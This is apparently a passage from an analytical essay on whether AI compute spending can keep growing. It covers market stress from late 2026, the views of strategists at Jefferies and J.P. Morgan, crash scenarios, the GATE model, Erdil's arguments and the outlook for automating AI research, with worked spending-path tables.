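AI chips are also being put to use faster than fiber was, which favors AI. Most of the fiber laid in the 1990s was still unused when the boom ended, whereas AI chips in 2026 are so scarce that customers rent them as soon as they are running. *AI's Shot Clock*, an essay on a personal website, argues that fiber was a bad investment because profits came too late, while power plants of the 1880s were good investments because they reached high utilization quickly. AI data centers look more like the power plants. But much of the demand for them comes from AI developers that are spending investors' money, so high utilization is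 weaker evidence of good returns than it would be if the developers' customers covered all of that spending.

### Markets since October 2026

In October 2026, investors became less patient with the companies that depend most on debt. Firmus, a data center operator backed by Nvidia, shelved a $5 billion share offering in Australia for lack of interest, according to The Straits Times' *‘Brutal session’ for chip stocks shows AI trade is turning*. Four months after CoreWeave issued bonds due in 2032, their price fell below 80 cents on the dollar, a level investors usually associate with distress (CNA's *Global tech rout loses steam*). At that price, a buyer would earn about five percentage points a year more than the original interest rate, so CoreWeave could hardly have sold new bonds on its old terms that week.

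South Korea suffered most, because two memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, made up 44% of its main share index, the KOSPI, in May. The index fell 7.57% on October 15, leaving it 40.4% below its June peak (Lee, *Black Thursday*, 2026). US shares rose slightly that day but fell again a week later, when the Nasdaq was down 2.8% during trading (The Korea Times, *Worldwide drops for AI stocks send Wall Street toward its worst day*, 2026). The companies in the Nasdaq 100 were on course to lose more than $2 trillion in value, or about 6%, in October.

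It is hard to say how much of this was about AI, because US inflation was also higher than expected, ten-year government bonds yielded more than 5%, and the war with Iran had pushed up oil prices. Higher interest rates usually hurt fast-growing companies even if nobody changes their view of the business. But Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, who helps finance his customers' chips, said that capital could become a bigger constraint on AI than chips, memory or electricity (Mint's *Crash! KOSPI in free fall?*).

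Falling share prices can make shareholders unhappy long before they change a company's budget. The companies that do most of the spending didn't cut back. Meta, Alphabet and Amazon all increased their spending forecasts in the same month, and Meta planned to raise a record $97.5 billion from investors.

The market swung in both directions in November. CoreWeave's shares rose almost 25% on November 11 after it reported that revenue had grown 168% in a year, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks rebound as CoreWeave reignites AI rally* (2026). By November 17, the S&P 500 had fallen to its lowest close since July. The next day, AI shares jumped because Nvidia's forecast reassured investors about demand, even though the company's longtime chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just left, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI stocks rally as Nvidia outlook calms demand fears* (2026). Nvidia expects revenue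 to grow 75% in its fiscal year ending in January 2028, according to NDTV Profit's *US Stock Market Today*.

Anthropic's record $81 billion share offering later that month is the best evidence that investors were still willing to wait. This evidence is somewhat limited because seven technology companies, including the chip makers AMD and Micron, had agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares. If those purchases were part of the offering, almost a third of the money came from companies that may have had business reasons to support it.

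### Jefferies and J.P. Morgan Private Bank

Christopher Wood, a strategist at Jefferies, thinks the investment boom may end much earlier than most people expect. Since October, buyers have demanded higher yields on bonds from Amazon, Alphabet and Meta relative to government debt. The price of insurance against a default by Oracle or CoreWeave has risen sharply. The hyperscalers' older businesses are also growing more slowly. Alphabet's search revenue grew 12% in the year to September, down from 19% in March, and Amazon's online store sales grew only 2%.

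Jefferies was right to worry about cash. In August, it expected the largest hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to fall from $7 billion in the second quarter to minus $12 billion in the third. Third-quarter free cash flow at Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta totaled about minus $26 billion. Rising bond yields are weaker evidence that investors will soon stop waiting. The yield on a $3.1 billion CoreWeave financing rose from 7.62% to 8.36%, which adds only about $23 million a year to the costs of a company with $13 billion in revenue. Higher yields matter more as a sign that lenders may refuse the next loan.

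Grace Peters of J.P. Morgan Private Bank is more optimistic. The bank expects the five hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to reach its lowest point in 2027 and turn positive in 2028, a year before S&P Global Ratings expects it to recover. She points out that three of the largest hyperscalers spent less than analysts expected in the third quarter, and that analysts are raising their spending forecasts by less than at any time since late 2023. Customers' outstanding cloud orders grew by more than 140% in a year. She also thinks local opposition to new data centers could help the hyperscalers by making their existing ones more valuable.

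Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Microsoft spent less partly because capacity it had ordered arrived late, which only delays that spending. Many of the outstanding orders come from AI developers that still need investors' money to pay for them. Peters also recommends buying the hyperscalers' shares, and her bank manages money for clients who might buy them.

Wood and Peters disagree about whether shareholders will do well, but both expect spending to grow more slowly. In Wood's forecast, lenders force companies to slow down, while in Peters's, slower growth in spending is one reason free cash flow recovers. Growth would slow even under existing plans. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are expected to spend $1.04 trillion in 2027, about 40% more than in 2026, whereas hyperscaler capex has recently grown about 70% a year.

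Strategists on another JPMorgan team calculated in October how much growth the technology sector could fund by itself. In 2026, listed technology companies worldwide should generate about $2.2 trillion in operating cash flow and spend $1.8 trillion on capex and research, according to Wallstreetcn. If spending grew 25% a year and cash flow 20%, the sector would still have a small surplus in 2030. But if spending doubled in 2027, it would exceed cash flow by about $1 trillion that year. The surplus also depends partly on that spending, because much of the chip makers' cash comes from the hyperscalers' capex.

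### What a crash would do to compute

A crash would slow the growth of compute, but most of the slowdown would happen even if spending leveled off. The table compares four spending paths after 2027. It assumes that purchases in 2027 supply 60% of the compute in use at the end of that year, that each dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute as it did the year before, and that no chips wear out.

| Spending after 2027 | Compute at the end of 2030, relative to 2027 | At the end of 2032 |
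| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles every year | 21 times | 160 times |
| Grows 25% a year | 7 times | 23 times |
| Stays flat | 4.7 times | 10 times |
| Halves in 2028 and stays there | 2.8 times | 5.6 times |

At this rate of improvement, half the budget buys as much compute as the full budget did about two years earlier. A crash that halved spending would therefore put the industry up to two years behind a plateau. The gap would actually be somewhat larger, because replacing worn-out chips takes a bigger share of a smaller budget. By comparison, a plateau would fall sixteenfold behind continued doubling by 2032.

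Companies that survived a crash could buy chips and data centers cheaply. Global Crossing, which had spent billions of dollars on a worldwide fiber network, went bankrupt in January 2002. Later that year, two Asian companies agreed to buy 61.5% of it for $250 million. If an AI developer could buy bankrupt companies' chips at 30% of the normal price, each dollar would buy as much compute as it normally would after three and a half years of progress in chips.

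These sales would change who owns the chips without adding to the world's supply. The largest training runs could still keep growing for a year or two if the surviving companies took over a larger share of the industry's compute, so a forecaster who looked only at frontier models might not notice the crash at first. But the survivors would have to buy quickly, while the chips still had most of their value, and they would need cash when almost nobody wanted to lend.

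The damage depends on which companies fail. The smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI account for only about $80 billion of the $1.8 trillion that JPMorgan's strategists counted. The strategists expect stronger companies to take over the construction if the smaller ones get into trouble.

A loss of confidence in the hyperscalers would be far more serious, partly because the US economy has come to depend on their spending. Jefferies credits AI capex with about two thirds of US economic growth in the year to September 2026. A sharp fall in that spending could help cause a recession, which would leave customers with less money for advertising, cloud services and AI subscriptions. The hyperscalers would then lose some of the income they use to build data centers.

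Spending could also take years to recover after investors regained their confidence. Chip makers would probably cancel new factories during a crash, and a factory they restarted in 2031 might not produce many chips until 2035 or later.

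## Whether automation can pay for its own expansion

More compute lets AI do more tasks, customers pay for the additional work, and developers spend the money on more compute. This loop already operates inside AI companies. On current evidence, it is probably too weak to keep compute growing 3.5-fold a year through the 2030s, unless AI takes over a large part of the economy's work or learns to do AI research with little additional hardware.

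### How strong the loop has to be

Suppose revenue rises by b percent whenever compute rises by 1%. A tenfold increase in compute then multiplies revenue by 10^b. If companies always spend the same share of revenue on hardware, spending grows as fast as revenue, and compute grows faster because chips also improve. For b below 1, growth eventually settles at

yearly growth in compute = (yearly growth in price-performance)^(1 / (1 − b)).

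The table assumes that price-performance grows 1.4 times a year.

| b | Revenue after a tenfold increase in compute | Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | unchanged | none | 1.4 times |
| 0.25 | 1.8 times | 1.1 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 2.7 times | 3.8 times |

To keep compute growing 3.5 times a year, b has to be about 0.73. If it is above 1, growth keeps accelerating.

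The value of b also determines whether an additional chip pays for itself. Anthropic and OpenAI earn about $14,000 a year per H100 equivalent. If b is 0.5, an additional one brings in half as much, or $7,000. With 60% of that available for hardware, the owner needs more than seven years to recover the roughly $31,000 spent on an H100 equivalent and its share of the building at OpenAI's Abilene site, which is longer than most chips last.

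The share of revenue that companies reinvest matters less for long-run growth. Raising it from 60% to 90% would increase spending by half, but only once. Spending in 2026 was five to seven times AI revenue because shareholders, lenders and older businesses paid for most of it. AI revenue would have to reach $1.5 trillion for 60% of it to cover that year's $900 billion in spending. Until then, much of the growth in revenue may replace outside money rather than increase spending.

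The loop amplifies the effect of cheaper hardware. With b at 0.5, compute doubles each year if price-performance grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, but grows by a factor of only 1.44 if price-performance grows by a factor of 1.2. Better algorithms can add to growth in the same way. If they raised revenue by 20% a year without additional compute, compute in the first case would grow by a factor of 2.8 a year instead of 2.

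The value of b is hard to measure. OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while its revenue run rate grew tenfold, which suggests a value of about 0.8. In the first ten months of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute grew about 3.2-fold and their revenue 4.5-fold, which suggests 1.3. Both figures are too high, because better algorithms and wider adoption would have raised revenue even if compute had stayed the same.

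Benchmark scores give another estimate of b. A regression used in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) implies that a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AI Futures Project found that the leading developer's revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points. Together, these figures put b at 1. With the slower revenue growth that the AI Futures Project expects, b would be 0.7 to 0.8, still about enough to keep compute growing at its old pace.

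This is the best quantitative argument that AI can finance its own growth, but the AI Futures Project's fit ignores competition and changes in margins. It is also weak evidence about an industry earning trillions, which would have to sell AI for many kinds of work that AI does poorly today. A value below 0.7 therefore seems more likely for the 2030s.

Cunningham and colleagues include in their theory a feedback loop in which AI revenue pays for more compute, and they consider it obvious that individual companies already benefit from it. They leave it out of their main calculation because they expect large economic feedback loops to be slower, and because including it would require five more estimates. One of these is how much AI raises economic output, for which they found little evidence. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their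 firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

GATE is a model of the world economy whose core dynamic, according to Epoch AI, is an automation feedback loop. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes three linked modules.

The AI development module turns investment into effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms:

change in effective compute = gains from better software − losses from aging chips + new purchases

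Unlike better software, which makes every existing chip more useful, better hardware helps only when someone buys new chips. The paper estimates that about 30% of computing hardware wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Expanding capacity quickly is disproportionately expensive because factories and suppliers can't increase output fast enough.

The automation module converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can do. After a takeoff point, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points to that share. For example, if full automation takes 10,000 times as much compute as the takeoff point, each tenfold increase automates another quarter of the tasks that AI could not do at that point. Compute also limits how many copies of the AI, or "digital workers", can run at once.

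In the macroeconomic module, digital workers, people, machinery and natural resources together produce the world's output. Tasks that AI can't do limit how much the other tasks can add to output, just as a company with unlimited programmers would still need electricians. A single planner decides how much output to invest in chips, research and other capital, aiming to maximize people's consumption over time.

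In the basic version of the model announced in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the planner knows exactly how much compute each level of automation takes, so it invests long before AI produces much. The paper reports that AI investment may exceed 10% of world output, about fifty times its level at the time. In the model, economic growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year, and even under conservative assumptions the world can build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

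In the default results of *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), the planner invests 24% of world output in AI in 2025, and the economy grows 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call that growth rate extremely unlikely. They then made the planner more cautious by assuming a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks, and by making the planner undervalue research. AI investment still came to about 15% of world output, more than fifteen times what companies spent in 2026.

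Potlogea and Ho see this gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. A simpler explanation for much of it is that the planner counts everything people gain from AI, while an investor receives only part of what customers pay. If customers keep three quarters of the savings when AI replaces paid work, an investment can be excellent for society and still lose money. The planner also doesn't have to borrow, since *GATE* leaves out interest rates, prices and competition between companies. The model can therefore help show whether a huge AI buildout would be worth its cost to society, but not whether anyone would finance it.

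Yafah Edelman's rule is that investors fund up to about ten times current revenue. By that rule, AI would have to earn about $2.5 trillion a year, 19 times the combined revenue run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI, before investors would provide the $25 trillion that the planner in the GATE model invests immediately. Her objection to GATE seems right about the next few years, and it means automation would pay for its own expansion much more slowly than in the model.

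### Erdil and broad automation

Ege Erdil also expects AI to accelerate economic growth eventually, but only after it has automated much of the economy. At that point, AI could help build factories, produce chips and raise productivity in every industry that supplies data centers. Automating only a few kinds of work would leave most bottlenecks in place. For example, an unlimited supply of AI programmers would not by itself produce more memory chips.

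Erdil concludes that this loop is no reason to expect full automation of remote work much sooner, because it becomes strong only when AI can already do most of that work. In GATE, the loop becomes strong a little earlier. Economic growth in its default simulation may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. Under the cautious assumptions, and if displaced workers can't move to other tasks, growth is still 12% a year when AI has automated 40%.

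Automating 30% of work would still be an enormous change. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, said in the Epoch AI podcast with Edelman that people in the US spend about 30% of their working time on tasks that AI could do without a robot. GATE's turning point would therefore come when AI had automated nearly all remote work. Sevilla expected that automating those tasks over a decade would raise economic growth to perhaps 10% a year, and thought faster growth would require robots.

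However, AI companies can expand without faster economic growth if customers shift money from wages to AI. Spending of $1 trillion a year on AI hardware and data centers is less than 1% of world output, and a tenfold increase would still bring it to only about 8%. Erdil's argument is a stronger reason to doubt explosive economic growth before broad automation than to doubt several more years of rapid growth in the AI industry.

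His own forecast also depends on such growth. Erdil assumes that AI will need at least as much compute to do all remote work as the brains of the people who do it now. He estimates a human brain at 10^15 FLOP per second, so all the brains in the world add up to about 10^25. He expects one dollar to buy 3 × 10^20 FLOP in 2045. Spending of $10 trillion a year would then provide

3 × 10^20 × 10^13 / (3.15 × 10^7 seconds per year) ≈ 10^26 FLOP per second,

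or about ten times the total for human brains. All of Nvidia's data center chips in late 2024 provided only 4 × 10^21. Nobody knows whether AI will use compute more or less efficiently than the brain, as Erdil acknowledges, so the threshold could be wrong by a large factor. But somebody would have to finance the $10 trillion a year even on his long timeline.

### Automating AI research first

Many short-timeline forecasters expect AI to automate its own research before investors lose patience. Better algorithms could then replace much of the compute that companies would otherwise buy.

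The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach a milestone called Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's simplest forecast uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate of the uplift was 2, and he expected Automated Coder to arrive at an uplift of about 20. He assumed that the uplift minus one doubles every five months.回The uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028.

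The forecast date for Automated Coder depends on weak data. METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2 in one study, but thought this was too low because enthusiastic AI users were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 would delay Automated Coder by a year. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. After a correction for an unusually good model, that rise implies a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027.

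Kokotajlo also compared events with his scenario *AI 2027*. If progress continues at 75% of the scenario's speed, Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028. The AI Futures Project's full model gives a 70% chance that it arrives by January 2030, though one of the model's authors lowers this to 60%. All these forecasts assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible. Most of the dates fall before or close to when rapid spending growth is likely to end.

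A modest speedup in research could make up for slower growth in compute. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, so researchers need a third as much compute each year to reach the same performance. If compute grew 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 7.5-fold a year to compensate. On a logarithmic scale, that is 1.8 times as fast as tripling every year.

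Erdil replies that researchers need compute for experiments, as well as ideas and code. Many important innovations work only at large scale, so researchers can't find or use them without large amounts of compute. He thinks automating a researcher's job may be about as hard as automating remote work in general, because the job involves much more than programming. Sevilla and Edelman think algorithmic progress most likely depends closely on compute. If growth in compute slowed to a tenth of its current rate, they would expect algorithmic progress to slow by the same factor.

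Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which a model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. Better algorithms then help only until algorithmic efficiency equals training compute. After that, even a brilliant automated researcher can't make further progress until the company buys more chips. They call this an extreme case, but they cite evidence that past algorithmic progress helped mostly at large scale. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their budgets were growing, in which case they might find different ones if budgets stopped growing.

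Erdil doesn't consider his objections decisive. He gives about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress will become ten times as fast for at least a few months while the world's compute no more than doubles.

Cunningham and colleagues made the most careful estimate of whether AI research can already sustain its own acceleration, meaning that progress would keep speeding up without more staff or compute. They multiply three quantities:

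loop strength = return to research × increase in research effort per index point × index points from better algorithms

The return to research is set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, or 6.5 points per unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself if each additional point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

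One estimate puts the actual increase at about 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported no clear benefit from AI in early 2025 but a fourfold uplift in 2026, and the company's models gained 16 points over roughly the same period. The 9% figure is less precise than it looks, because the fourfold figure comes from a survey and is probably too high. Programmers' speed is also only one part of research effort. But the effect of better models seems to be growing, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding rose 100-fold in six months.

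A 9% increase gives the loop a strength of about 0.6. At that strength, AI would eventually more than double the rate of algorithmic progress that additional staff and compute produce on their own. If staff and compute stopped growing, the acceleration would fade. At its current strength, research automation therefore makes each dollar of outside funding more useful, but developers still need the funding.

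This estimate is compatible with Kokotajlo's dates. If the index keeps rising 15 points a year, it will gain about 26 points in the 21 months before Automated Coder. If uplift rises from 2 to 20 over that period, it grows about 9% per point. AI could therefore take over programming in 2028 without making progress self-sustaining.

Stronger research automation might also bring in little revenue. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress will first accelerate in areas where computers can easily check the results, such as coding and mathematics, and remain slow in other work. Developers would then have much better programming agents but little to sell to most of the economy. They would also have to choose between using scarce compute for research and renting it to customers.

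### Three paths from $1 trillion

The table compares three paths for spending on AI compute. Each assumes that companies spend $1 trillion in 2028 and that price-performance keeps improving by a factor of 1.4 a year. Spending then stays flat, grows 10% a year, or grows 60% a year until it reaches $10 trillion in about 2033 and stays flat after that. The table also shows how much revenue companies would need in 2040 to pay for that year's purchases if 60% of revenue went to hardware.

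| Spending after 2028 | Spending in 2040 | Revenue needed in 2040 | Compute bought in 2040, relative to 2028 | Time to reach this at the old pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | $1 trillion | $1.7 trillion | 57 times | 3.2 years |
| Grows 10% a year | $3.1 trillion | $5.2 trillion | 178 times | 4.1 years |
| Grows 60% a year to $10 trillion, then flat | $10 trillion | $17 trillion | 567 times | 5.1 years |

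On the flat path, purchases after twelve years are 1.4^12, or about 57, times their 2028 level. Multiplying that by 1.1^12 gives 178 times, and multiplying it by 10 instead gives 567 times. At the old pace of 3.5 times a year, companies would have reached the highest of these figures in about five years.

Spending could grow 10% a year if b were only about 0.2, but 60% growth would require a b of almost 0.6 and would require AI companies to earn nearly as much as employers now pay for all remote work. If Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue grew at the third quarter's pace and then slowed as Erdil expects, it would not reach $17 trillion until around 2038. Investors would have to cover large shortfalls for about five years after spending reached $10 trillion.

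A much higher ceiling on yearly spending does not postpone the slowdown for long, as in Nesov's calculation for a single training system. Spending increases tenfold in 2.5 years if it grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, and in 2.9 years if it grows by a factor of 2.2. If investors responded to AI's success by raising the ceiling from $1 trillion to $10 trillion in 2028, growth at the old pace would therefore end around 2031. If spending kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year until 2040, it would reach about 500 times current world output.

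Raising spending that quickly would still matter in the early 2030s. Companies would buy 27 times as much compute in 2031 as in 2028, compared with 11 times if spending grew 60% a year. The two paths would meet when the slower one reached $10 trillion. If a decisive capability needed only a little more compute than companies could afford in 2028, the faster spending could bring it forward by a year or two.

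The results depend almost as much on price-performance as on spending.

| Yearly growth in price-performance | Flat spending | 10% yearly growth | Growth to $10 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 times | 9 times | 28 times | 89 times |
| 1.3 times | 23 times | 73 times | 233 times |
| 1.4 times | 57 times | 178 times | 567 times |
| 1.49 times | 120 times | 376 times | 1,200 times |

If the compute a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.2 a year, $10 trillion in 2040 would buy only about one and a half times as much compute as $1 trillion would with growth of 1.4 times a year. Slow improvement is more likely if spending stays flat, because chip makers would have less money for research. AI might help design better chips even then, but nobody has shown how much that would raise the growth rate.

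When AI reaches Erdil's threshold of 10^26 FLOP per second depends on both spending and how fast chips improve. In 2025, an H100 rented for about $2 an hour, which bought roughly 2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. If FLOP per dollar grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, AI reaches the threshold around 2040 on the path to $10 trillion, 2043 with 10% growth in spending and 2047 with flat spending. If it grows by a factor of 1.2 a year, the two growing paths reach the threshold around 2053 and the flat path around 2066. Ten times as much money therefore brings the threshold forward by about seven years at the faster rate of improvement and about thirteen at the slower one.

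The spending paths look even more alike under Besiroglu's rough rule that each thousandfold increase in compute brings one major new capability. If these capabilities arrive at random, the chance of at least one between 2028 and 2040 is 44% with flat spending, 53% with 10% growth and 60% on the path to $10 trillion. It would be 89% if compute kept growing 3.5-fold each year.
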